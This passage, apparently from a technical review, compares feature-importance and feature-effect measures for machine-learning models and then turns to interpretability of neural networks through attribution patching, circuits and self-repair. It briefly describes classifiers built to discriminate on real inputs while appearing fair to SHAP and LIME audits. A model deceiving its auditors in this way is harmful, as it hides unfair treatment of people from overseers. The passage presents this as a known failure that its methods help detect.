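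The first concerns v(S), the prediction when only some features are known. Software can fill in the unknown features with values from any patient, or only with values that are plausible given the known ones. Filling in values from any patient creates cases that never occur, as permutation importance does. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

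Using only plausible values avoids this but makes the contributions depend on which columns count as features. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features with averages of zero, and both are 1 in the case being explained. Each feature gets a contribution of ½. If we add an exact copy of the second feature to the data, the first feature's contribution rises to ⅔, and the second feature and its copy get ⅙ each, even though the model's predictions haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one of the duplicates were a sensitive feature such as race, two fairness audits of the same model could give different numbers.

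They also question the condition that contributions must add up across games, which seems natural only for models that are sums. When a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. Suppose the features are 10 and 0.1, so the prediction is 1 and each gets ½. Adding 0.1 to the second feature would double the prediction, but adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by only 1%. Someone who wants to change the prediction can't learn this from the equal shares.

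Even with one feature, a contribution can mislead someone about how changing the feature would affect the score. If the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and x averages 0 with a variance of 1, the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 has a score of 2, so x contributes +2. That score is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it, but the person might take the +2 to mean that a higher x would raise it.

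People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and the average prediction may poorly represent that alternative. It may not even match the prediction for any real case. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

### Replies and remedies

Researchers working with Shapley values had already proposed remedies for some of these problems, and Kumar and colleagues discuss several. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, so they ignore correlations when they fill in values. They also let the user choose the reference cases. For example, the user could compare the 50-year-old with other patients who have the complication. The reference would then be 22 days, and all three contributions would be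 zero.

Aas and colleagues, and Frye and colleagues, instead developed ways to generate realistic values for the unknown features. In a separate paper, Frye and colleagues use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the second of two duplicates is an effect of the first, its contribution is zero, and adding it doesn't change the other contributions. Kumar and colleagues reply that the results then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes, which they consider a significant limitation. They are right about the dependence, but any method that treats a cause and its copy differently needs this knowledge.

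A broader reply comes from Sarpong and Commey's survey of July 2026. They argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that many known failures, including those in Kumar and colleagues' paper, come from choices that nobody stated. They name five such choices:

- the value function, or what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, or what the prediction is compared with
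- the path from the reference to the case
- the perturbation distribution, or which altered cases count as nearby
- the conservation rule, or what quantity a method passes back through a neural network

Not every method involves all five choices. For example, integrated gradients needs a reference and a path, while the Shapley value needs a value function. The survey ends with a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

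On this view, it is correct for a contribution to change when the reference changes. This is a problem only if researchers don't say which reference they used, or if they present the result as the only possible one. The same goes for disagreement between methods. The survey cites a study by Krishna and others in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Before treating such a result as a real conflict, Sarpong and Commey would check that the methods explain the same output with the same features, compare their references and value functions, and measure their sampling error.

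This answers the objection about duplicate columns fairly well, since two auditors who state their choices can see why their numbers differ. It helps less with the product of 10 and 0.1, because a complete list of assumptions wouldn't make two equal shares useful to someone deciding which feature to change. Sarpong and Commey say that failures occur when people use a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. Kumar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they called for methods built around specific uses.

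### Importance as predictiveness

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes basing local importance instead on how much one's guess of the model's output should change after learning a feature's value. It calls SHAP and the similar method LIME "sensitivity analysis" because both work by altering inputs, although SHAP's scores are contributions in this report's terms.

Their method fits one function per feature, so that the model's output is roughly

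G + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over whichever features are known

where G is the guess when nothing is known (for yes-or-no predictions, the sum also passes through an S-shaped curve). During fitting, it repeatedly hides a random selection of features, so the sum has to give a reasonable guess from any selection. The importance of a feature for a case is fⱼ at that case's value. All of this uses predictions that the model has already made, so nobody has to run the model on altered cases.

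In the hospital model, where the features are independent, the best-fitting functions under squared error are exactly the Shapley values, so the 50-year-old gets 9.9, 0 and 0 again. The scores come apart when features are correlated. Take a 70-year-old, and add the unused year-of-birth column from before:

| Score | Age | Year of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.2 days per year | 0 |
| Shapley value, values from any patient | 4 days | 0 days |
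| Shapley value, plausible values only | 2 days | 2 days |
| Rule of Thumb, hiding half the features | 2.7 days | 2.7 days |

The last two numbers add up to more than 4 days because each feature is also used to guess the other when that one is hidden. Equal scores make sense for someone who wants to guess the model's output, since either feature works equally well, but they will mislead someone who wants to know which feature the model uses.

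Rawal and colleagues report a case where the two approaches give opposite directions for the same feature. For a 30-year-old whose predicted risk of diabetes was 0.235, age lowered the prediction according to their method and raised it according to SHAP. Both results can be right. Learning that someone is 30 may lower one's guess because of whatever else tends to go with being 30, even if changing only the age in this person's record would have the opposite effect.

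The strongest evidence for Rule of Thumb comes from models built to deceive, like those of Slack and others. In ten experiments with such models, SHAP and LIME ranked the sensitive feature as the most important in at most 5% of explanations, with one exception. Rule of Thumb did so in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment, and in 100% in six of them. It has an advantage here because the deception depends on artificial cases, which it never uses. For the same reason, it can explain systems that outsiders can't query. In data on Amazon's product rankings, it found that being sold by Amazon was an important feature, which an analysis of imitation models had missed. This feature helps predict the rankings, but the ranking system might be using something else correlated with it.

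Another test by Rawal and colleagues is less convincing. They altered the diabetes data so that age was uncorrelated with the disease, then trained a new model. Rule of Thumb gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. They take this as a reason to prefer their method for scientific discovery, but Rule of Thumb predicts the model's output, not the disease. In the hospital model, both Rule of Thumb and SHAP would give a code of 2 an importance of two days, although the code is meaningless.

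Because the method adds up one function per feature, it can also miss interactions entirely. If the output is the product of two independent features that each average zero, knowing one of them doesn't change the expected output, so the best-fitting functions are zero everywhere. When both features are 1, Rule of Thumb therefore gives each an importance of 0, whereas the Shapley value gives each ½.

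## Turning effects into importance scores

You can turn a feature's effects into an importance score by summarising them in one number. The choice of summary matters even when the model has only one feature. For example, if f = x² and x is evenly spread between −3 and 3, the slope at x is 2x. The upward slopes on the right cancel the equally steep downward slopes on the left, so the average slope is 0. But the average absolute slope is 3, and the predictions have a standard deviation of about 2.7. Ranking by average slope would put x level with a feature that the model ignores, although x determines every prediction.

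### The step that makes the difference

The four steps that Scholbeck and colleagues describe (sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation) can produce either an effect or an importance, depending on the aggregation step. If you add ten years to the ages of 1,000 patients and run the hospital model again, averaging the changes in prediction gives an effect, while averaging their squares or comparing the new predictions with the actual lengths of stay gives an importance.

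The intervention step varies between methods too, but not along the same line. Partial dependence and permutation importance both use feature values that occur in the data, although one is an effect and the other an importance. It is mostly the aggregation that separates them, and it usually combines several of these operations:

| Operation | What is lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taking absolute values or squares | Direction | Coefficients of 10 and −10 get the same score |
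| Averaging over cases | Shape, and differences between subgroups | Slopes of 3 and −3 average to 0 |
| Weighting by the feature distribution | Large effects in rare cases | The complication adds ten days but scores close to 0 |
| Dividing by the total of all scores | Units | A share of 50% could mean eight days or eight minutes |

The order in which you average the slopes and drop their signs also matters. In Herbinger and colleagues' example, x₁ has a slope of 3 for half of the cases and −3 for the other half, so it scores 0 if you average first and 3 if you drop the signs first.

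You can't reverse any of these operations. In her doctoral thesis, Herbinger names misleading interpretations caused by aggregation as one of two major limitations of global explanations. Averaging within subgroups, as in the wine example, loses less information. In his thesis, Scholbeck presents such conditional averages as a way to combine local explanations while staying faithful to the model.

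### Elementary effects

Sensitivity analysts met the problem of cancelling effects early on. In their article on machine learning and sensitivity analysis, Scholbeck and colleagues describe a method that Morris published in 1991. It works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point.
2. Change one feature by a fixed step, and divide the change in the prediction by the size of the step. The result is an elementary effect.
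3. From the new point, change the next feature, and continue until every feature has changed once.
4. Repeat from other starting points, and summarise each feature's elementary effects.

One path through the hospital model takes four runs, one for the starting point and one for each feature, so ten paths take 40 runs. Because the method needs so few runs, analysts often use it to screen out unimportant inputs before computing variance-based measures, which take more computing time. Critics object that changing one feature at a time leaves important regions unexplored.

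Morris summarised the elementary effects by their mean and standard deviation. Campolongo and colleagues later added the mean of their absolute values, because positive and negative effects can cancel out in the mean. For x² with a step of 2, the moves from −3 to −1, from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 3 give elementary effects of −4, 0 and 4. Their mean is 0, and the mean of their absolute values is about 2.7.

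Both means are worth reporting because comparing them recovers some of the information that each loses alone. If they are equal, the feature doesn't lower the prediction at any of the points tried. If the ordinary mean is near zero and the absolute mean is large, the feature matters, but it raises the prediction at some points and lowers it at others. The standard deviation helps reveal curves and interactions. It is 4 for x² and 0 for every feature in the hospital model.

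Analysts usually rescale the features to run from 0 to 1 before they start. With the earlier ranges, both means are 10 for the complication, 16 for age and 4 for the code. Each mean is the change in days when the feature goes from the bottom to the top of its range, so the choice of range affects the ranking here too.

### How flat is the curve?

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, start from the partial dependence curve. They had trained boosted trees to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa. The curves for overall quality, neighbourhood and living area varied a lot, while those for pool quality and the number of kitchens were almost flat. They therefore measure importance by how far a curve is from being flat:

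- For a numerical feature, the score is the standard deviation of the curve's values at the feature's different values.
- For a categorical feature, it is the highest value minus the lowest, divided by four.

On the Ames data, their ranking was close to the boosted trees' built-in importance ranking. The top three features were the same in both, but neighbourhood and living area swapped places.

In the hospital model, the curve for age has a standard deviation of 5.5 days when ages run from 10 to 90 in steps of ten. The complication scores 10/4 = 2.5, so age's score is about twice as large. The code scores 1.6 if we use the whole numbers from −2 to 2.

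Each age counts once, however many patients have it, so the score depends on the grid. It would be 4.7 with every whole year from 10 to 90, and 8 with only the ages 10, 50 and 90. Scholbeck and colleagues restate the formula in almost identical form in their paper on the four steps, but they sum over patients instead of distinct values, which weights the score by the feature distribution. Age then scores 4, because most patients are near the middle of the range.

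Dividing by four gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For a yes-or-no feature, the estimate is correct if about one case in 15 is a "yes". Only one patient in 100 has the complication, so the actual standard deviation of its curve is about 1 day. If we used actual standard deviations for both features, age would outrank the complication by 4 to 1, as it does on Achen's dispersion importance.

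The score handles curved effects well. Greenwell and colleagues tested it on a standard function of ten features, five of which have no influence. One term is 20(x₃ − 0.5)², which has the same problem as x²: its average slope is zero, because x₃ runs from 0 to 1. Another term is 5x₅, which has a constant slope of 5. The two features have nearly the same exact scores, 1.49 for x₃ and 1.44 for x₅. For a neural network trained on 500 cases, the score ranked all five influential features above the other five. Two older methods, which use the network's connection weights, each ranked an irrelevant feature above an influential one.

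The scores don't show the direction of an effect, though. In y = 1 + 3x₁ − 5x₂, with both features evenly spread between 0 and 1, the exact scores are 0.87 and 1.44, and they would be the same if both slopes were positive. Greenwell and colleagues also scored five features in a model of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Frequency scored highest at 5.5, followed by a measure of thickness at 3.3. The curves show that the predicted noise falls as either of them rises, but the scores don't. Greenwell and colleagues recommend studying the curves together with the scores, which is easy because the scores are computed from the curves.

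Losing the subgroups is more serious, because the curve doesn't show them either. In Herbinger and colleagues' example, x₁ has a flat curve and therefore a score of 0, although it affects the outcome in every case.

Greenwell and colleagues have a separate check for interactions. They hold one feature at each of its values in turn, compute the other feature's score, and measure how much the scores vary. Then they swap the two features and average the results. On the test function, they used this check to find the only pair that really interacts, which an established alternative missed. But because the score ignores the sign of an effect, half of the check can miss an interaction. In Herbinger and colleagues' example, x₁ scores 1.7 whatever the value of x₃, because slopes of 3 and −3 give the same standard deviation. Only the other half, which varies x₃ and holds x₁ fixed, would reveal the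 interaction.

### Averaging the size of contributions

Shapley values divide one prediction among the features. To get a feature's importance score for the whole population, people usually drop the sign of its contribution to each patient's prediction and average the results. If they kept the signs, every feature in the hospital model would score zero, because its contributions measure distance from the average prediction and therefore average zero across patients.

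The mean absolute Shapley value is 3.2 days for age, 0.8 for the code and 0.2 for the complication, so age now scores about 16 times as high as the complication. The complication's contribution is 9.9 days for the one patient in 100 who has it and −0.1 days for each of the other 99, so half of its score comes from patients who don't have it.

If we ranked features by their largest contribution instead of their average, the complication would come first with 9.9 days, followed by age with 8 days for a 90-year-old. A doctor who wants to know which features can greatly lengthen an individual stay might prefer this ranking, but one unusual patient can change it.

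The mean absolute Shapley value does better than Greenwell's score when subgroups have opposite effects, because it removes the signs before averaging. In Herbinger and colleagues' example, x₁ scores 0.75 and x₃ scores 0.86, compared with 0 and 0.58 on Greenwell's score. Averaging the signed Shapley values among cases with the same value of the feature gives an effect again. Parr and colleagues note that these averages are points on a centred partial dependence curve. For 70-year-olds in the hospital, the average is 4 days.

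The same numbers can therefore be read as effects or as importances, and papers use both names. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls a feature's contribution to a single prediction its "importance value", while Scholbeck and colleagues count it as a local feature effect. Neither name fits perfectly. Like an effect, a contribution has a direction and is measured in days, but it doesn't describe any change to the patient. Calling it an importance value suggests that age has no importance for a 50-year-old.

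### Impact and importance

Parr and colleagues define two scores that differ only in how they weight the feature's values. Both use the height of a partial dependence curve relative to its height at the feature's lowest value. For age, this is the number of days each age adds compared with the age of the youngest patient.

impact = average height, with each different value counting once

importance = average height, with each value counting as often as it occurs

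Each is then a share of the total over all features. In the hospital model, if we treat the complication as a number that is 0 or 1, the results are:

| Feature | Impact | Share of impact | Importance | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complication | 5 days | 33% | 0.1 days | 1% |
| Age | 8 days | 53% | 8 days | 79% |
| Code | 2 days | 13% | 2 days | 20% |

Weighting doesn't change the scores for age and the code, because their distributions are symmetrical, but it reduces the complication's score from 5 days to 0.1. Parr and colleagues want the weighted score for choosing a model's features and the unweighted one for business or medical insight. The complication fits this distinction, because a model that leaves it out would be almost as accurate on average, but anyone treating patients should know that it adds ten days.

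Measuring from the lowest value also causes problems. If the hospital recorded "no complication" as 1 and "complication" as 0, the importance of the feature would rise from 0.1 to 9.9 days and overtake that of age, although every prediction would stay the same. Parr and colleagues recognise the problem for features whose categories have no natural order. In their example, a feature has four categories with effects of 0, 1, 1 and 1. Its average height is 3/4 measured from the first category and 1/4 measured from the second. They therefore measure categorical features from the average of the curve, and acknowledge that this is closer to SHAP's approach, which they had rejected for numerical features. But a numerical feature can also have an unusual lowest value. For example, admitting a single newborn would raise the importance of age from 8 to 10 days.

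Turning scores into shares makes them easier to compare, but the shares depend on which other features are in the model. If the hospital removed the code, age's share of impact would rise from 53% to 62%, even though the model would use age exactly as before. Someone who sees only the shares also can't tell whether any feature makes a big enough difference to matter.

Parr and colleagues complain mainly about the model, as their comparison of SHAP rankings on the Boston house prices shows. The linear model accounted for 73% of the variance in new data, so they trust its ranking less. The other three models each accounted for more than 85%, but their rankings still differed. For example, the random forest gave the number of rooms much more weight than the boosted trees did. All the scores came from the same fifth of the houses, so a difference in the feature distribution can't explain why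 the rankings differed.

Their own method estimates the curves directly from the data, which avoids this source of disagreement. It is harder to show that the resulting impact scores are right. Parr and colleagues tested the method by training models on its highest-ranked features and measuring the models' errors. This tests importance, and they acknowledge using it as a proxy. A method could pass this test and still give a poor estimate of how many days the complication adds.

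All of these scores are in days and come from the same three straight lines:

| Score | Complication | Age | Code | Age compared with complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute mean of elementary effects | 10 | 16 | 4 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Parr and colleagues' impact | 5 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Greenwell and colleagues' score | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 16 to 1 |
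| Parr and colleagues' importance | 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 80 to 1 |

The scores differ mostly because some depend on how many patients have each value and others don't. In their article on sensitivity analysis, Scholbeck and colleagues write that machine learning has no definition of ground-truth importance, and that scores from different methods often can't be compared. I think the hospital example supports this, since no further fact about the model would show that 2.2 to 1 is right and 16 to 1 is wrong.

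### Importance drawn as a curve

One can also start from an importance score and display it in the way people usually display effects. Casalicchio and colleagues do this with permutation importance. They set a feature to a given value for one case and record how much the loss changes:

change in loss for patient i at age a = L(yᵢ, f(a, rᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, rᵢ))

Plotting this against the age a gives an individual conditional importance curve, and averaging the curves of all patients gives a partial importance curve. ICE curves and partial dependence are constructed the same way, but with predictions instead of losses. Averaging the partial importance curve over the patients' ages gives the permutation importance.

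For age in the hospital model, the partial importance at age a is 16 + 0.04(a − 50)²:

| Everyone's age set to | Average prediction | Average rise in squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 days | 80 |
| 30 | 8.1 days | 32 |
| 50 | 12.1 days | 16 |
| 70 | 16.1 days | 32 |
| 90 | 20.1 days | 80 |

The average prediction increases steadily with age, whereas the rise in loss, in the last column, is U-shaped. The rise is lowest at 50 because that is the average age, so replacing everyone's age with 50 adds the least error to the predictions. Someone who read the column as an effect might wrongly conclude that 50-year-olds do best. The column's average over the patients is 32, the permutation importance from before.

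The curve can contain information that the single score leaves out. The code N has a permutation importance of 0, but its partial importance curve is n² − 1, where n is the code assigned to every patient. Setting every code to 0 lowers the loss by 1, and setting it to 2 or −2 raises it by 3. These changes cancel out over all patients. The hospital could learn from the curve's minimum, at n = 0, that its model would improve if it ignored the code. Retraining without the code showed the same thing but required a new model.

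Casalicchio and colleagues suggest using the individual curves to find suspicious cases that strongly influence the overall score. For the 70-year-old who had a predicted stay of 25 days but went home after 28, changing the age to 85 would make the prediction exactly right and lower the squared loss by 9. That could be a reason to check whether someone entered the wrong age, but the patient may simply have stayed longer than the model predicted.

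### One formula, three games

Permutation importance applies a familiar intervention to the loss. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, make this kind of substitution systematic. They start from F_S(x), the average prediction when you know only the features in the set S, and define three games, which differ in what they treat as the payoff of a set:

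- The local game uses the prediction for one case, F_S(x₀).
- The sensitivity game uses the variance of F_S across all cases.
- The risk game uses the average loss of F_S, with a minus sign so that higher is better.

A feature's score is how much the payoff rises when you add the feature. In the hospital model, where the features are independent and their terms add up, the results are:

| Payoff | Complication | Age | Code |
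|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the 50-year-old with the complication | 9.9 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Variance of the predictions | 0.99 | 16 | 1 |
| Reduction in squared loss | 0.99 | 16 | −1 |

The variance and the loss disagree only about the code.

When features interact, the score also depends on which other features you already know when you add this one. Fumagalli and colleagues call the score a pure effect if you know none of the others, a full effect if you know all of them, and a partial effect if you use the Shapley value, which splits each interaction equally among the features involved. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the features are independent and average zero, if all three features equal 1, x₁ has a pure effect of 1, a partial effect of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.8 and a full effect of 3. Fumagalli and colleagues use "effect" in all three games, so the word can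 refer to days, variance or loss.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on this choice. Fumagalli and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" from −1 to 1. The word "but" had a negative pure effect, because by itself it lowers the rating slightly, and a positive partial effect, because it raises the rating when combined with "bad" or "enjoyable". In a model of Californian house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variance but a strong full effect, because it interacts with latitude and longitude.

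They reduce the choice of method to four questions:

1. Do you want to explain one case or the model's general behaviour?
2. Are you interested in single features, groups or interactions?
3. How far should the explanation reflect the feature distribution?
4. How far should it reflect interactions?

This list is useful but leaves out the choice between variance and loss. Someone who wants to explain the model's general behaviour could pick either, and would get 1 or −1 for the code.

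Fumagalli and colleagues classify permutation importance as a full effect in the risk game, which is only approximately right for their formula. The game averages the predictions over all the ages a patient might have had and then computes the loss, which gives age a score of 16. Permutation importance computes the loss for each replacement age and then averages the losses, which gives 32. The order can also change whether a feature looks harmful or merely useless. The code, for example, scores −1 in the game but 0 under permutation importance.

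### Shapley values of the loss

The partial effect in the risk game is SAGE, a method from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). SAGE defines a feature's importance as the predictive power it gives the model. It measures the predictive power of a set of features by how much the loss falls compared with always predicting the average, and uses the Shapley value to divide that power among the features.

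In the hospital, always predicting 12.1 days gives an expected loss of 16.99 plus the variance that no feature can explain. The model reduces this loss by 15.99. SAGE divides this reduction among the features, giving 0.99 to the complication, 16 to age and −1 to the code.

Covert and colleagues show that SAGE is also the average, over all cases, of Shapley values that explain the loss of each prediction. It is similar to the mean absolute Shapley value, but it can keep the signs. A positive value means that the feature improves a prediction, whether the feature raises or lowers it, so the positive and negative values of a useful feature don't cancel out to zero. The code has a mean absolute Shapley value of 0.8, four times the complication's, but a negative SAGE value.

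Other methods based on predictive power remove one feature from the full model or build a model with one feature alone. Covert and colleagues object that removing one feature makes perfect copies, such as age and year of birth, look unimportant, and that a model with one feature misses features that are useful only together. SAGE considers every combination and gives perfect copies equal credit, so age and year of birth would each get 8.

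That holds for the definition, but the software works differently. It fills in missing features with values from any case, because plausible values are hard to generate. Year of birth would then score 0 and age would score 16, since the model uses only age. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in the features less. A user who has read only the definition could easily take that 0 to mean that year of birth contains no information about the stay.

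### "Effect size" without a direction

*AICO* uses the language of both effect and importance for one quantity, the change in a case's loss when you mask a feature. It calls this change the "feature effect", and describes its size as the feature's "effect size" for that case and the median over all test cases as the feature's importance. The method is mainly a test for statistical significance. It treats a feature as significant if the median is reliably above zero, and it needs few assumptions because the test only counts how many predictions get worse.

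Masking depends on the type of feature. A numerical feature usually gets its average value, so every patient in the hospital would be treated as 50 years old. For half of the patients, this moves the prediction by less than 2.7 days. Even if the model made no other errors, the median change in squared loss would be only about 7. A yes-or-no feature gets the opposite value, so everyone without the complication would be treated as having it. If the model's errors are symmetric around zero, the median change in squared loss for the complication is 100.

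The complication now scores at least 14 times as high as age, whereas age scored 16 times as high as the complication on the mean absolute Shapley value. The complication's rarity no longer lowers its score, because masking gives every patient the opposite of their actual value. Masking with the average of 0.01 instead would change the prediction by only 0.1 days for 99 patients in 100, and the median would be close to zero. *AICO* recommends the opposite value so that the masked value always differs from the original and is one that really occurs. Both aims are sensible, but they make scores for yes-or-no features hard to compare with scores for numerical ones.

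Using the median instead of the mean makes the ranking more stable when the data is noisy, but the score can miss a feature that matters in fewer than half of the cases. If the dose of a drug affected the stay only for the 1% of patients with the complication, masking the dose would change nothing for the other 99%, and its importance would be 0.

"Effect size" is a common term in statistics for the magnitude of whatever a test is about, and *AICO* uses it consistently within its own definitions. But readers who know the term from regression may expect a signed number of days, whereas the complication's 100 is in squared days and has no direction.

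## Features inside neural networks

The features so far have all been inputs, such as a patient's age, but a neural network also computes features of its own. A language model, for example, predicts the next word of a text by turning each word into a list of numbers and passing the lists through many layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model then turns the final total into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. An internal feature can be a single unit in a layer or a direction, which is a particular combination of many units. Unlike age, an internal feature comes without a name, so researchers have to work out what it stands for as well as what it does.

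Many of these directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's numbers x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a feature's direction and has length 1, each f is that feature's activation (how strongly the feature is present in this text), and b is a constant. Nearly all the activations are zero on any given text, which makes it easier to guess what each feature stands for.

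### Switching a feature off

To measure what an internal feature does, researchers replace its activation with another value, let the model finish its computation, and record how an output measure changes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the term indirect effect for this change:

IE = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

Here x is the text, m is the output measure, a is the feature's activation and a′ is the replacement. In their example, x is "The teacher", m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", and a′ is the activation of the same feature on "The teachers". When there is no second text to compare with, they set a′ to 0, which switches the feature off. Other researchers use the feature's average activation, or its activation on an unrelated text.

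The formula is a forward difference, and the replacement value sets the step size. But changing an internal feature also changes whatever later layers compute from it, unlike changing a patient's age, which leaves the rest of the record alone.

Measuring the indirect effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, and there can be tens of thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates it from a slope instead:

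IE ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (a′ − a)

Estimating every effect takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the slopes for all the features at once. As with input features, a slope at one point can mislead when the function is curved. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate except in the earliest layers, where the estimates were too low, so they used integrated gradients instead, with ten points between the two values. *AtP* (2024) found a different failure, in which positive and negative effects cancel out and the estimate misses an important component. *AtP\**, a variant of the method from the same year, deals with this failure.

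Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show how to spot a bad estimate without measuring the exact effect. For a single activation, the main part of the error is

½ × curvature × (a′ − a)²

They divide the size of this term by the size of the estimate. If the result is well below 1, the estimate is probably sound. At about 1, the true effect could be twice the estimate or zero, and above 1 it could have the opposite sign. The curvature comes mostly from the later layers. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature, and using the component's curvature to correct the estimates made them worse than leaving them uncorrected.

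### One number, two uses

Marks and colleagues introduce the indirect effect as a measure of importance. They ignore its sign and keep the features whose effects exceed a threshold. These features form a circuit, the part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. In a small language model, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the circuits' advantage, because some of the nodes were error terms that combine everything the autoencoder missed.

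With its sign, the same number predicts what switching the feature off will do. Take an invented model that is completing "The keys to the cabinet", and let m be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Three features matter:

m = 0.9 + 0.5 × (plural subject) − 0.4 × (singular noun nearby) + 3 × (plural verb)

| Feature | Activation | Change in m if switched off | Change in m from adding one unit |
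|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 4 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Singular noun nearby | 3 | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Plural verb | 0.1 | −0.3 | +3.0 |

Currently m is 2.0, so the model assigns "are" the higher probability. Someone looking for the circuit ranks the features by the absolute values in the third column, which puts the plural subject first. With a threshold of 1, the circuit also includes the singular noun but leaves out the plural verb.

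Suppose an engineer wants the model to choose "are" more reliably. Switching off the most important feature would reduce m to 0, leaving the model with no preference. Switching off the singular-noun feature would raise m to 3.2. If the engineer can strengthen a feature instead, the best choice is the plural-verb feature, which ranks last and isn't in the circuit. m rises more steeply with this feature than with any other, but the feature scores low because it is barely active in this sentence.

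One use can also follow the other. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it was only 61.9% accurate. They found the classifier's circuit, had a person judge which of its features were irrelevant to the task, and switched those off, which raised the accuracy to 88.5%. The importance ranking made the list of features short enough for a person to read, but it couldn't show which ones to remove.

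### When later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured two effects of each layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's answer while the outputs of all other layers stay the same. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let the later layers respond. The indirect effect in Marks and colleagues' formula is a total effect in this sense, whereas McGrath and colleagues use the term only for the part of the total effect that passes through later layers.

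For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also deprive later layers of information. When they removed one attention layer (the kind that moves information between words), a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some late layers of another kind, which normally lower the answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

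At that rate, removing a layer that adds 1 to the logit lowers the logit by only about 0.3. This layer would rank below one that adds 0.5 and has no backup if the ranking used total effect, but above it if the ranking used direct effect. The 0.3 is the right number for someone who plans to remove the layer, but it is a poor guide to how the intact model arrives at its answer. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a controlled effect as evidence about the manipulation and requires further evidence for an explanation of the unmodified computation.

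Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour on ordinary text when they removed single attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected, so removing a head that had been raising the correct word's logit made the logit go up. In those cases the head's direct effect was to raise the logit, but its total effect was to lower it. Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from a rescaling step at the end of the network. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model then divides by a smaller number, which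 amplifies everything that is left.

Self-repair also hides the components that do the repairing. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 scores "Mary" higher than "John", by an average of 2.57 logits across sentences of this kind. Three attention heads help produce the correct name. But when Gong, Lu and colleagues switched off all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the margin changed by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensated.

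Switching off heads one at a time in the intact model would hardly reveal the backups. If you rank all the heads by the effect of switching each one off, a backup has about a 60% chance of ranking above a non-backup head, compared with 50% by chance. Gong and colleagues instead ranked the heads by how much their effects grew once the three main heads were gone, which raised the figure to 94%. Age and year of birth pose the same problem in the hospital data.

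The word "backup" suggests that these heads wait for something to fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are at work all along. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two features in each model that carried about half of the signal. Instead of just switching these off, they changed their signal in steps. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later feature contributed to the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

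contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main features. Of the 81 later features that the main ones could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A feature with a negative slope counteracts the main signal in the intact model. This effect disappears along with the signal, which looks like repair.

The lines predicted the contributions at doses of ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these features, which Ahmad and colleagues chose because they promote or suppress words to do with truth. Beyond a dose of −1, the lines no longer fit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from the largest GPT-2 and attributed 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair to components outside the group already known to suppress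 copied words. This could be real backup, but some of those components may already have been pushing against the signal unnoticed.

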